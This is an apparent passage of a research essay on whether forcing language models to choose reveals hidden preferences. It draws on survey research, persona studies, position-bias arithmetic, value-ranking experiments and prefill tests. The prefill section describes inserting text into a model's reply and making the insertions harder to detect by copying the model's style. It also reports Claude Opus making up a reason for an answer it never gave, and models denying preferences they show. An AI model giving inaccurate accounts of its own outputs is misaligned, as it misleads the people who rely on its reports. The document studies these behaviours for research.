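A researcher could test whether forced answers reveal a model's preferences by first training a known preference into it. Buchanan and Foster have already trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. If someone also trained such a model to deny having preferences, they could force it to choose and check its answers against the trained attitude. A match would show that forcing can reveal a preference the model denies having, but not that ordinary models have preferences to reveal.

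Blindsight is also compatible with the weak-lean interpretation. A patient with extremely faint vision might say "I see nothing" out of caution and still guess well. That caution corresponds to the threshold c in the earlier formula. Above-chance guessing alone doesn't show how faint the signal is.

### Opinions about laws that nobody knows

Surveys provide the main human evidence against forcing. Smith reports that in a 1980 study by Bishop and colleagues, 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took sides on a law that did not exist. When Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure laws, 26 to 31% offered opinions. Hardly any of these people could have had a view of the law before the interviewer mentioned it.

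Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, attribute people's opinions on made-up issues largely to pressure from the way interviewers ask questions and handle "don't know" replies. HuffPost reports that in one experiment on a fictitious Public Affairs Act, offering the reply "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share of people who gave an opinion from 24% to 4%.

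The answers were not all random, however. Smith describes people who guessed what the law did from its name. Someone who supports efforts to curb inflation might assume that the Monetary Control Act does this and so support it, though the Act dealt with bank regulation. The answer reflects a real attitude to inflation, not an opinion of the Act. A forced answer from a model could mislead in the same way. A model that picks the poem over the rental contract may have a general tendency to speak well of creative work and no preference between these two tasks.

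*Fictitious issues revisited*, a British study, also rejects the idea of a mental coin toss. It found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on invented issues, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first. Having just said they were interested, they may have felt they ought to have a view. An invented earlier turn in which a model says it likes tea might similarly push its later answers towards consistency with that claim.

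People can give unstable answers even about real laws. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports that opinions on the USA Patriot Act, which few people knew much about, varied greatly with simple changes to the wording and the response options.

Nobody knows exactly how many survey answers are guesses, but the attempt to find out is useful for research on models. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. As Smith explains, Converse divided them into people with fixed opinions and people who answered at random, and this division fitted the changes in answers to one question, about power and housing, almost perfectly. Critics such as Christopher Achen replied that most people had steady opinions and that the questions measured them badly.

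This dispute is hard to settle with only three answers per question. In a hypothetical test, a researcher asks a model 100 two-option questions, each in three wordings. The model might have a firm preference on 64 questions and pick at random on the other 36. Or it might lean one way on every question and pick the favoured option 90% of the time. If each pick is independent, the model would be expected to choose the same option in all three wordings on about 73 questions in either case.

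| Expected result | Firm on 64, random on 36 | 90% lean on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that change sides between any two wordings | 18 | 18 |
| Questions with the same answer in all three wordings | 73 | 73 |

Asking each question in ten wordings shows the difference between the two scenarios. In the first, 64 questions get the same answer every time and the answers to the rest split roughly evenly, while in the second a typical question gets about one dissenting answer. Researchers can ask a model the same question as often as they like without it remembering its earlier answers, which is a clear advantage over interviewing people.

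Evidence from human surveys also supports withholding "don't know". In his 1991 account of satisficing, Jon Krosnick argued that people often avoid the mental work of forming an answer, and that offering a "don't know" option encourages this. Krosnick and colleagues tested the idea with nine experiments in three household surveys, reported in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002). They found that offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality.

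Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, returned to this question in an online survey of 4,810 Americans. Leaving out the "don't know" option changed the estimates on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points. The effects were mainly on less prominent issues and among people with little political knowledge. People who had the option and didn't use it were also more confident in their answers. One respondent, who had to pick a side on the estate tax after first answering "don't know", wrote that the answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid". So forcing people to answer does little harm when they have an opinion, but more when they don't. Before relying on this, a researcher studying a model would have to know whether the model has an opinion on the question being asked.

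The comparison with surveys has other limits. Krosnick's explanation depends on effort, but a model that replies with a single token does about the same amount of computation whichever label it gives. Embarrassment at seeming ignorant has no obvious counterpart in a model, though training to follow instructions may have a similar effect. The usual error is also the opposite, since people without an opinion tend to invent one, while a chat model may deny a preference it has. Finally, a pollster can tolerate individual guesses that cancel out across thousands of people, but a researcher studying one model wants to know about that model.

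### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different results in five tests: swapping the order of the options, changing the forcing method, adding a neutral option, asking the model afterwards whether it stands by its choice, and giving the choice consequences. For example, the model might have to do the task it picked, or accept extra work to get it.

No single test is decisive. A model with a strong hidden preference may take a neutral option, or disown its answer afterwards, because it has learned to deny having preferences. Swapping the order of the options and changing the method of forcing avoid this problem and can expose many artifacts, but a model that adopts the same character however it is forced would pass both tests. The consequences of a preference are most informative when they appear in ordinary work, without a prompt that evokes another speaker. The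 table gives the result to expect if each explanation were the only one at work.

| Test | Hidden preference | Very weak lean | Artifact of the method | Different character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the option order | Same option wins clearly | Same option wins narrowly over many trials, and order can easily outweigh the lean | Choice follows the position, if position produced it | Same option wins if the same character returns |
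| Change the forcing method | Same option wins clearly | Small majority for the same option, sometimes lost in the noise | Majority changes with the method | Choice changes when the method evokes someone else |
| Add a neutral option | Favoured option still wins, unless the disclaimer habit carries over | Mostly neutral answers | Neutral answers, or whichever option the format favours | Depends on whether the character has a taste in the matter |
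| Ask afterwards | Model stands by the choice, unless the disclaimer returns | Model calls it a close decision or changes its mind easily | Model disowns the choice or makes up a reason | Model stands by it in character and disowns it as the assistant |
| Give the choice consequences | Model accepts a cost to get its option | Even a small cost reverses the choice | Choice does not carry over to ordinary work | Choice carries over only while the character is speaking |

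## Forced answers when there is no preference to report

To see what forcing an answer does when there is no preference to report, researchers need a case where they know none exists. They can't check this for a model's own tastes, but they can invent a person, state that the person doesn't care, and ask the model to choose on that person's behalf. If the choices still favor one option, something other than the person's preference must explain it.

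### A user who is indifferent to colour

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, studied simulations in which a model stands in for a consumer or a survey respondent. Their prompts described a user's attitude to risk and then asked about something unrelated. In one question, two phone cases have the same price, fit and grip, and the model has to pick vivid tangerine or muted pewter for the user. The researchers changed only the attitude to risk and measured how far the choice moved:

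S = |P(tangerine | risk-seeking) − P(tangerine | cautious)|.

If a model picks tangerine for 80% of risk-seeking users and 30% of cautious ones, S is 0.5. The researchers counted anything above 0.15 as a shift. A model can score a perfect zero without splitting its choices evenly for an indifferent user, for example by picking pewter every time, whatever the user's attitude to risk.

Five open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters answered 477 test cases. Some cases paired risk with colour, and others paired patience with a taste for sounds. In the colour cases, the prompt either said nothing about colour, gave the user a colour preference, or said that the user had no leaning. When the prompt stated a strong preference, the choice shifted in at most 3.6% of cases. When it said that the user had no leaning, the choice shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases, depending on the model. Results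 were similar on 160 new questions, where the choice shifted in 51% to 81% of cases when the prompt said that the user had no leaning.

In 1,240 cases, the choice shifted a lot both with and without the statement of indifference, and in 1,237 of them it shifted in the same direction both times. The models apparently associate taking risks with loud colours, and telling them that the user is indifferent to colour doesn't remove the association. For four of the five models, the main prompt also included an instruction to use the description wherever it was relevant, which might have encouraged the shifts. But when Ren and colleagues left the instruction out, the answers to all 20 of their questions about risk and colour still shifted in all six models they checked.

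These choices are misleading as evidence about colour preferences, even if they are not mistakes. A daring person with no colour preference who has to choose between two phone cases may well take the orange one. But a researcher who saw only the forced answers would conclude that the risk-seeking user likes tangerine, although the prompt had ruled this out.

### Reporting indifference and choosing anyway

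To check whether the models had overlooked the sentence about indifference, Ren and colleagues gave them the same description and the same two options in three separate tasks. In the first, the model reported which preference the description stated, with "indifferent" and "not stated" among the answers. In the second, it had to choose one of the two options for the user. The third added two answers to that choice, one for indifference and one for too little information. The researchers computed the probability of each permitted answer, and in the typical prompt these probabilities summed to nearly 1.

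The table shows the results for 40 new questions about risk and colour, all with a user whom the prompt declared indifferent to colour.

| Model | Correctly reports indifference | Shift in the forced choice | Shift with neutral answers available | Picks "indifferent" when available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 98% | 0.97 | 0.25 | 86% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 99% | 0.73 | 0.49 | 68% |
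| OLMo 2 32B | 99% | 0.59 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 90% | 0.39 | 0.08 | 89% |

Every model could report that the user was indifferent, but the attitude to risk still influenced the colour each one chose. Across the study's four pairs of attributes, the report was accurate in 777 of 800 comparisons, yet the forced choice still shifted in 515 of those 777. The effect was weaker for some pairs. When the choice was between a red and a blue of matching intensity, OLMo 2's answer shifted on none of 40 questions and Gemma 2's on 39.

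Allowing the models to answer "indifferent" usually reduced the shift, but not in every model. With a shift of 0.97, Gemma's answers for risk-seeking and cautious users hardly overlapped, even though the same listed answer was correct for both. OLMo answered "indifferent" to almost every question about colour, but on questions about risk, where the description did state a preference, that preference had only 28% of its normal effect. Presumably OLMo picked a neutral answer there too.

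Ren and colleagues also gave the user a tie-breaking rule, telling two models that when options differ only in colour, the user takes whichever comes first in the list. The models followed the rule with a probability of only 0.62 to 0.83, and 6 to 18 of every 20 questions still shifted.

The leftover association can affect a choice about something else. In 60 investment questions, models chose between a volatile and a stable fund for a user who was indifferent to colour, and the prompt said the brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, the models picked it 95 percentage points more often for risk-seeking users than for cautious ones. Swapping the colours reduced the difference to 69.5 points. Three of the five models showed this effect, including two that correctly reported the user's indifference to colour at least 97% of the time.

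### Rankings that leave the question open

A question can also lack an answer because the available information doesn't settle it. Suppose someone ranks tea first, then coffee, water and juice. We can't tell from this ranking whether she would prefer tea and juice together or coffee and water, because the first pair contains both her favourite drink and her least favourite. She would clearly prefer tea and water to coffee and juice, because she ranks tea above coffee and water above juice.

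Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models rankings of 50 or more items and asked them to compare bundles of those items. The rankings settled some comparisons and left others open. The main prompts listed no answers, so the models were free to reply that nobody could tell. They were right nearly every time on the settled comparisons. On the open ones they almost always named a bundle, usually the one containing the highest-ranked item. The researchers gave separate figures for replies in which the model stated that choosing by the highest-ranked item was an assumption.

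| Model | Replied that the ranking doesn't settle it | Chose a bundle and stated the assumption | All other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 3% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 17% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A stated assumption makes the answer more useful. "Tea and juice, if she cares most about her favourite" is a reasonable answer, and a reader can reject the condition. But if a researcher's software records only the chosen bundle, the condition is lost and the reply looks the same as a confident one. The same happens when a model writes "if I had to choose, tea" about itself and the software records only "tea".

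The models applied their rule very consistently, even when one bundle contained a single highly ranked item and the other more than 20 lower-ranked ones. Claude and gpt-oss-120b named a bundle in all 60 open comparisons, both at the ordinary temperature and at temperature 0. When Hosseini and colleagues let the models write programs, the programs ranked the bundles by a similar assumption and never checked whether the question had an answer. A researcher who took consistency as the sign of a real preference would have found one in every case.

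Models that are unsure don't necessarily split their forced answers evenly, either. In another test, an item was part of a tie that straddled a cut-off, as when coffee and water tie for second place and the question is whether coffee is in the top two. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time when it could. In a version that allowed only yes or no, nearly all of the uncertain replies across the models became "yes". (That version also asked the model to write out the top items first, so the missing option may not be the whole cause.)

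Adding a "not enough information" option had mixed effects. In one set of questions, the model had to work out a ranking from 150 separate comparisons. Claude never acknowledged that a question was open until the researchers added this option, and then it did so almost every time. But on the questions that did have an answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33% because it chose the option there too. Gemini's accuracy stayed at 100%.

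### What carries over to a model's own preferences

Both studies are about other people's preferences, so their rates are weak evidence of how often a model invents a preference of its own. The described user's indifference is written in the prompt. If a model is itself indifferent between tea and coffee, that isn't written anywhere and would have to be a fact about how the model responds to the two drinks. Developers also train models to deny having preferences of their own, but have no comparable reason to train them to deny that a user has any. This may be why the models in the second study so readily gave an answer when they could have declined.

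The studies do rule out some inferences from forced answers. The argument for a hidden preference is based on a model denying that it has a preference, then leaning consistently towards one option when forced to choose. In the phone-case experiment, the models did the same when answering for a user who really was indifferent. A model can therefore state indifference accurately and still lean strongly when forced, so the lean alone can't show that the statement was false.

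In the phone-case experiment, the lean came from an irrelevant detail about the user. When a model chooses for itself, a system prompt or an earlier part of the conversation could have the same effect. Researchers can test for this by changing such a detail and repeating the question. If a model picks tea after a conversation about meditation and coffee after one about deadlines, its forced answers depend on the conversation at least as much as on the drinks.

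A choice between two identical options is the closest thing to a case where a model is known to have no preference of its own. When Buchanan and Foster gave models a choice between identical portfolios, most models nearly always picked the same label.

### Separating position from content

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the list. Researchers can estimate it by asking each question in both orders. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing an option to the probability of not choosing it. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

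Let p₁ be the share of answers that name tea when tea comes first, and p₂ the share when it comes second. Suppose the content adds d to the log-odds of tea, and being first adds α, while being second subtracts it:

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) = d + α

log(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) = d − α.

Adding the two lines and halving gives d, and subtracting them and halving gives α. If a model picks tea 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Then

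d = (2.20 − 0.41) / 2 ≈ 0.90

α = (2.20 + 0.41) / 2 ≈ 1.30.

This model's answers depend more on the position of the options than on their content, but the content still shifts them towards tea. Setting α to zero removes the position effect, and converting d back into a probability then gives tea a share of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.90)), or about 71%. The table compares this correction with a simple average of the two shares.

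| Tea chosen when first | Tea chosen when second | d | α | Corrected share | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 0.90 | 1.30 | 71% | 65% |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 2.20 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 40% | 2.10 | 2.50 | 89% | 70% |

In the second row, the model picks the first option 90% of the time, and content has no effect. The simple average also works for that row, but it understates the lean in the first and last rows. A share near 100% has little room to rise, so a strong position effect hides some of the effect of content.

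The correction needs many answers to be precise. With 100 answers in each order, the standard error of d in the first row is about 0.20, so a range of two standard errors either side runs from a corrected share of 62% to 78%. The correction also fails when a model picks the first option every time, because the log-odds are then infinite. If the software always takes the most probable answer and the model picks whichever drink is listed first, the researcher learns only that d is smaller in size than α. The model may still lean towards one of the drinks, so researchers who discard such pairs as inconsistent, or score them as ties, can miss a real but weak preference.

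The formula has two unknowns and is calculated from two measurements, so it fits any pair of shares, and a good fit is not evidence that it is right. Researchers can check it by estimating α on many pairs of options. If α varies widely, the position effect depends on the content, and an average correction taken from other questions could be badly wrong. Researchers also have to separate the effect of position from the effect of the label, because if the first option is always A, a habit of picking the first option looks the same as a habit of picking A. Ren and colleagues therefore varied both the order of the options and the codes attached to them.

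The phone-case results survived this balancing, so position can't explain them. Ren and colleagues also used the same arithmetic to split the log-odds into a part common to both kinds of user and a part that changed with the described attitude to risk or patience. After a statement of indifference, the changing part kept a median of 37% to 87% of its original size, depending on the model. A statement of a strong preference cut it to between 3% and 14%, and also pushed the common part far to one side, which makes the remaining effect hard to see in the probabilities. If the user's attitude to risk moves the log-odds by 3, the probability moves from 18% to 82% around an even split, but stays above 99.9% around log-odds of 10.

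The corrected share therefore still reflects any associations with the words, such as the link between risk-taking and bright colours, as well as any preference the model has.

Balancing also doesn't always recover the right size of an effect. In the investment questions, pairing each fund equally often with the vivid and the muted brochure cancelled the advantage of either irrelevant colour. But in four of the five models, the balanced estimate of how much the user's attitude to risk mattered was less than 90% of the estimate without any brochure colours.

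### Whether a result belongs to the model or the test

Features of a format other than position can also influence a forced answer, as when paraphrasing reversed answers on the Political Compass Test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identified and tested three assumptions behind studies that give models social science survey questions to find out which culture's values they match. The first, stability, is that the match with a culture is a property of the model and not an artifact of the test's design. The second, extrapolability, is that a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

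Khan and colleagues concluded that the survey methods have significant limitations and that researchers should routinely check whether their results hold when the test changes. For forced answers, the assumption that matters most is stability. A claim that a model prefers tea assumes that it would still prefer tea if the options were reversed or the question used a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers make a second assumption, that one choice reflects a broader preference, when they generalise from a forced choice of tea over coffee to a taste for mild drinks, for example. If that assumption fails, each forced answer is evidence about one question only.

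Mahajan and colleagues cite this work when they warn that two-option questions can introduce substantial artifacts. In their own experiment, they varied only whether the format let the model remain neutral.

### Sixteen values with and without a neutral answer

Researchers compared two ways of ranking 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity, in 24 models. The list of values came from earlier work by Chiu and colleagues, who drew it from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. For the abstract ranking, the model chose which of two values should take priority when they conflict. Every pair appeared in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 16 × 15 × 5 = 1,200 questions. The researchers ranked the values by how often each was chosen.

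In the second part, the model chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. In one, it was an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Another model had already marked which values supported each action. Each choice counted as a win for the values supporting the chosen action and a loss for those supporting the other. The researchers converted these results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

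In a two-option version, the model had to take a side. A four-option version added one answer for equal importance and one for "it depends" or "I cannot decide". The researchers then compared the two rankings by Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ gᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is 16 and gᵢ is the number of places between a value's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

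| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Two options | Varied greatly between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Four options | Two options | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Four options | Four options | Near zero or negative for many models |

As the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from 0.2 to 0.7, the typical distance between a value's two positions fell from about six places to about three and a half. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 items have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so chance would often produce a correlation as high as 0.2 but is very unlikely to produce one as high as 0.7.

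On the abstract questions, between 48.2% and 100% of the models' replies were neutral, and Qwen3 8B mostly answered "it depends". In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 largely kept taking sides, but versions of Mistral 3 8B were neutral in nearly all cases.

In the second protocol, more capable models also had better-matching rankings. Among the 16 models scored on Epoch's capabilities index, the rank correlation between capability and match was 0.58. The linear correlation was weaker, at 0.42, and not statistically significant. The other two protocols showed no such link.

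Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own abstract ranking into the system prompt as a strict list of priorities and repeated the dilemmas. The models' choices rarely moved closer to the ranking and often moved further from it. The correlation fell in every Claude model they tested. Perhaps the models could not apply a list of 16 priorities to a concrete case. Liu and colleagues had found that a similar prompt worked much better with three values than with six.

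### What dropping the neutral replies does

Mahajan and colleagues removed neutral replies before ranking the values. They reasoned that neutral replies give no direction and that keeping them would create too many ties for a full ranking. This choice affects both of their main results.

The option to abstain probably helped in the second protocol, because the model could skip close comparisons and mostly answer those where it had a firmer preference. Its forced answers to the other abstract questions may have depended on wording or position, which would have added noise to the first protocol's ranking. A researcher could test this by taking the two-option answers and keeping only the pairs on which the same model later chose a side voluntarily. If the correlation then rose to about 0.7, forcing would have changed the firm preferences little and mainly mixed them with arbitrary answers.

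In the third protocol, dropping neutral replies left too little data for a reliable ranking. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 abstract questions. If a model is neutral 48.2% of the time, about 78 decisive comparisons remain for each value. If it is neutral 95% of the time, only seven or eight remain, and the 3,000 dilemmas shrink to 150. The researchers left out models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. A correlation near zero between two such rankings may mean only that both are mostly noise, so it doesn't show that the model's values contradict its decisions.

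A ranking of win rates also ignores how rarely a value won. An invented example shows how much this can matter.

| Value | Wins | Losses | Neutral | Win rate without neutral replies | Win rate with neutral as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 3 | 0 | 147 | 100% | 51% |
| Privacy | 60 | 20 | 70 | 75% | 63% |

Truthfulness ranks first if the researcher drops the neutral replies and second if each of them counts as half a win. With the neutral replies dropped, it wins every comparison, but only three remain, perhaps all against the same low-ranked value. Counting half-wins isn't obviously right either, since it treats "it depends" as a statement that the two values are equal. A researcher can report both rankings, along with the number of decisive comparisons for each value.

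The rise to 0.7 is nevertheless evidence for forced answers. The dilemmas in that protocol allowed only two actions, and the choices agreed fairly well with the priorities in Llama 3.1 405B's unforced answers in a different format. There would be no reason to expect this agreement if the choices had come only from the position of the options or the pressure to answer. Both sets of answers may still reflect common associations in the training text, for example that truthfulness usually sounds more important than creativity.

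### Why a model might choose the neutral option

A neutral answer is not necessarily more truthful than a forced one. Developers train models to be even-handed on questions about values, and both-sides answers often end with "it depends". When a multiple-choice question offers "it depends" as option D, a model can choose it out of habit and still follow the instructions. A model that always gives the neutral answer may therefore have no preference among the options, or it may have learned never to state one.

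The wording of the neutral option also makes it hard to tell why a model chose it. In the five versions used by Mahajan and colleagues, the fourth answer combined "it depends" with phrases such as "cannot decide" or "cannot say without more details". A model could pick it because the values are incomparable, the right priority changes with the situation, the question is too vague, or the model avoids value judgments. The researchers acknowledge that "depends" can be a valid position on a complex moral question, but they count all neutral replies together.

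The other two studies suggest that models' tendency to choose a neutral answer varies. In the study by Ren and colleagues, when the prompt stated that a user had a strong colour preference, models gave "indifferent" a probability of at most 1.6%. But in the study by Hosseini and colleagues, the option "not enough information" led Claude to stop answering questions it had been answering correctly. We can't tell from either result how often a model would choose a neutral answer about itself, where a trained disclaimer could make that choice more likely.

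Researchers could estimate the habit by including pairs with an obvious winner, such as a hot cup of tea against the same tea gone cold. Let h be the probability that the model picks the neutral answer out of habit, whatever the options are, and w the probability that it does so otherwise because it has no clear preference. The share of neutral replies is then

N = h + (1 − h)w.

When one option is obviously better, w should be close to zero, so N is roughly h. Suppose the model is neutral on 60% of these obvious pairs and 80% of the ordinary ones. Then w = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, so the model has no clear preference on about half of the ordinary pairs, well below the raw figure of 80%. The estimate assumes that the habit is equally strong for both sets, so the obvious pairs should be on the same subject as the ordinary ones. For questions about values, the obvious pairs could be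 dilemmas in which one action is both more honest and more protective of privacy.

Separate answers for "equally good", "can't compare them" and "I have no preferences" would help too, although a model may not use the labels consistently. The small-improvement test can check the first two, and it can also help show whether a model gives the neutral answer out of habit. If the model gives that answer even when the choice is between tea with a biscuit and the same tea without one, the reply probably has little to do with the options.

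## Whether models stand by answers written for them

If a model prefers tea, it should be hard to make it argue for coffee. A researcher can test this by starting the model's reply with words in favour of coffee, a leading prefill, and seeing whether the model goes on praising coffee or turns back to tea. The researcher can then ask the model whether it wrote the inserted words itself. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* used both tests.

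### How the experiment worked

GPT-5 wrote 3,000 low-stakes questions for the study, about everyday choices such as pizza or tacos, and removing duplicates left 1,527. GPT-5 then phrased each question in seven ways, all with a mild insistence prompt such as "If you had to choose" or "Please just choose one". A question counted as stable for a model only if the model chose the same option for all seven phrasings.

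A model that chose at random would pass this filter on a given question with probability 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64, so only about 24 of the 1,527 questions would pass by chance. The filter also rejects many real leanings, since a model that picks tea 90% of the time passes with probability 0.9⁷ + 0.1⁷, or about 48%.

The researchers found 22 models that accept prefills and kept the eight that had at least 327 stable questions, the smallest number that would reliably distinguish a 60% rate from an even split.

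| Model | Stable questions | Share of the 1,527 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 673 | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 667 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 652 | 43% |
| Qwen3-coder | 633 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 578 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 494 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 458 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 346 | 23% |

Even the most consistent model failed the filter on more than half the questions, although the questions were about harmless subjects and the prompts pressed for a choice. A single balanced reply or disclaimer removed a question, so the results cover only questions that the model answers readily and consistently.

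A model that always picks the first option could pass the filter, because GPT-5's instructions for the seven phrasings did not include reversing the options. Such a habit is unlikely to explain much of Opus's result. In the six examples that the researchers drew at random for publication, Opus preferred the first option three times and the second three times.

For each stable question, the researchers then inserted text in one of three places: unfinished reasoning, roughly the first 25 words of a direct answer, or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for "one final answer". The text favoured either the option the model had not chosen (opposing text) or, as a control, its usual choice (supporting text). In the main runs, the tested model had written the text itself on request, so the style was less likely to reveal that the text had been inserted. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each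 text without the rest of the reply, and the researchers dropped any text if it couldn't tell which option was favoured.

They measured two outcomes, detection and resistance. Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, says that some of its earlier text was not its own. It had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. Resistance means that its final position moves away from the option the inserted text favoured. Another model judged resistance and also counted replies that shifted to "both are good", so resistance doesn't always mean a return to the original choice.

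### What Claude Opus 4.5 did with opposing text

Opus flagged opposing text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the researchers inserted it, and never flagged a reply that was its own. It moved away from inserted reasoning 48.6% of the time. The table divides its replies by whether it flagged the text and whether it moved away from it. The second and fourth columns are calculated from the published overall rates and may be off by about a percentage point.

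| Inserted text | Flagged and resisted | Flagged but followed | Resisted without flagging | Followed without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 24% | 11% | 25% | 40% |
| Start of a direct answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Complete earlier answer | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

With direct answers, Opus usually followed the inserted text even when it later said that the text was not its own. In the other two cases, it more often returned to its own choice while accepting the inserted words as its own. Across all the models and conditions, how well a model detected insertions had almost no correlation (0.08) with how much it resisted them.

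Of the three, the direct answers are the most like an ordinary leading prefill. Opus followed them about four times in five, although it had picked the other option in all seven phrasings. A researcher who recorded those replies as preferences would mostly have recorded the inserted text. However, a model can have a preference and still continue a half-written sentence that goes against it, so following the text doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary.

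When Opus went back on the inserted answer, it signalled the change with a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" in 62.6% of replies. One inserted sentence claimed that colour-coding folders works "in ways that text labels simply" and broke off there. Opus completed it with "cannot match" and then said that it would lean towards text labels.

### Why models turn back

A model might resist any text that someone else has written for it, whichever option the text favours. Texts that support the model's usual choice test for this. If the model had no leaning, its "usual choice" would be an arbitrary label, and it should resist supporting texts as often as opposing ones.

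The researchers calculated an odds ratio, dividing the odds that a model resists opposing text by the odds that it resists supporting text. Equal resistance gives a ratio of 1. Across the eight models, the ratio ranged from 6.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 32.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. If a model resisted supporting text 2% of the time, a ratio of 6.5 would mean it resisted opposing text about 12% of the time, and a ratio of 32.4 would mean about 40%.

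These ratios can be converted into an estimate of the leaning with the method used earlier for position bias. Let d be the model's leaning towards its usual choice, in log-odds, and s the push from the inserted text, which is assumed to be equally strong in both directions. If every reply ends with one of the two options, then

log-odds of resisting opposing text = d − s

log-odds of resisting supporting text = −d − s.

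The difference is 2d, so d is half the logarithm of the odds ratio. For Opus, d = 1.74, which means it would pick its usual option 85% of the time with no push either way. For Haiku, d = 0.94, or 72%. Both are low for questions that passed a seven-out-of-seven filter. The inserted text may weaken the leaning as well as push against it, and averaging over questions with leanings of different strengths also lowers the estimate.

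A further test included questions that Opus had answered less consistently. Opus resisted opposing text more often when more of the seven phrasings had produced the same original choice, while detection hardly changed. The consistency of a forced answer therefore predicted some of the model's behaviour beyond the prompts that produced it, as we would expect if the answer reflects a disposition.

Resistance was higher on weightier subjects. Opus resisted inserted reasoning 86.8% of the time on 331 questions about power-seeking, deception and everyday morality. But some of these questions have obvious answers. One asks whether a trip to renew a driving licence is more pleasant with or without rude staff and a wait of several hours. Resisting the inserted reasoning on such a question may only show that the model can answer it correctly.

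### Why models disown the text

Detection depended much more on style. The researchers had other models paraphrase the inserted texts while keeping the argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 in Opus, 5.7 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 in Haiku, but made no difference in Gemini 3 Flash. Across the models, paraphrasing had essentially no effect on resistance once the researchers accounted for the direction of the text.

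Imitating Opus's style made inserted text harder for it to detect. When the writer of the inserted text had five of Opus's real replies to copy from, Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for direct answers and from 9% to zero for earlier answers. Its resistance also fell, but by less.

The researchers also had Opus explain its verdicts, and another model sorted the reasons in 2,322 cases where Opus had flagged the text. For inserted reasoning, 97% of the explanations mentioned an odd structure, mainly the visible tag that marks the start of reasoning. Opus rarely writes this tag in reply to a casual question, but the researchers needed it because they could not write into Claude's hidden reasoning. For direct answers, 76.6% of the explanations mentioned style and 57.2% mentioned experiences or preferences that Opus said it doesn't have.

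The last reason is a disclaimer of having preferences at all. In one case, the inserted text had picked chewy gummies, and Opus argued that the reply was suspicious because Opus has no "genuine snack preferences". But the test only included questions on which Opus had chosen the same option in all seven phrasings, and here it had chosen the other snack every time. When a model disowns a forced answer, it may therefore be repeating what it has learned to say about itself, without checking whether it leaned towards that option.

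A model can also treat an answer it never gave as its own. After the researchers inserted an earlier reply in favour of a manicured lawn, Opus switched to a wildflower garden and made up a reason for the inserted reply, writing that its first answer had "leaned toward what's conventionally valued".

### How the follow-up question changes the verdict

Detection rates were low partly because the model had to answer immediately. Detection accuracy is the average of the share of inserted texts that the model flags and the share of genuine replies that it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. With opposing reasoning, Opus scored 72% on the standard question in this comparison. It scored 86% when the question explained how prefills work and what signs to look for, and 96% when it could reason before answering. For earlier answers, its accuracy rose from near chance to between 69% and 72%. Accuracy fell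 in every condition when the question didn't mention prefill attacks.

Warning Opus in advance that someone might have written part of its reply raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points and its detection by 24 to 28 points. The warning also made Opus more likely to move away from its own unaltered replies. In the version with an earlier answer, it did so 12% of the time, up from 1%.

The answer to "did you write that?" therefore also depends on how the question is worded. For some models, the answer carries almost no information. When the researchers inserted texts rewritten in pirate dialect, Opus flagged 93.2% of them and Sonnet 99.7%, but DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076, so if it claims a forced answer as its own, that claim has no value as evidence.

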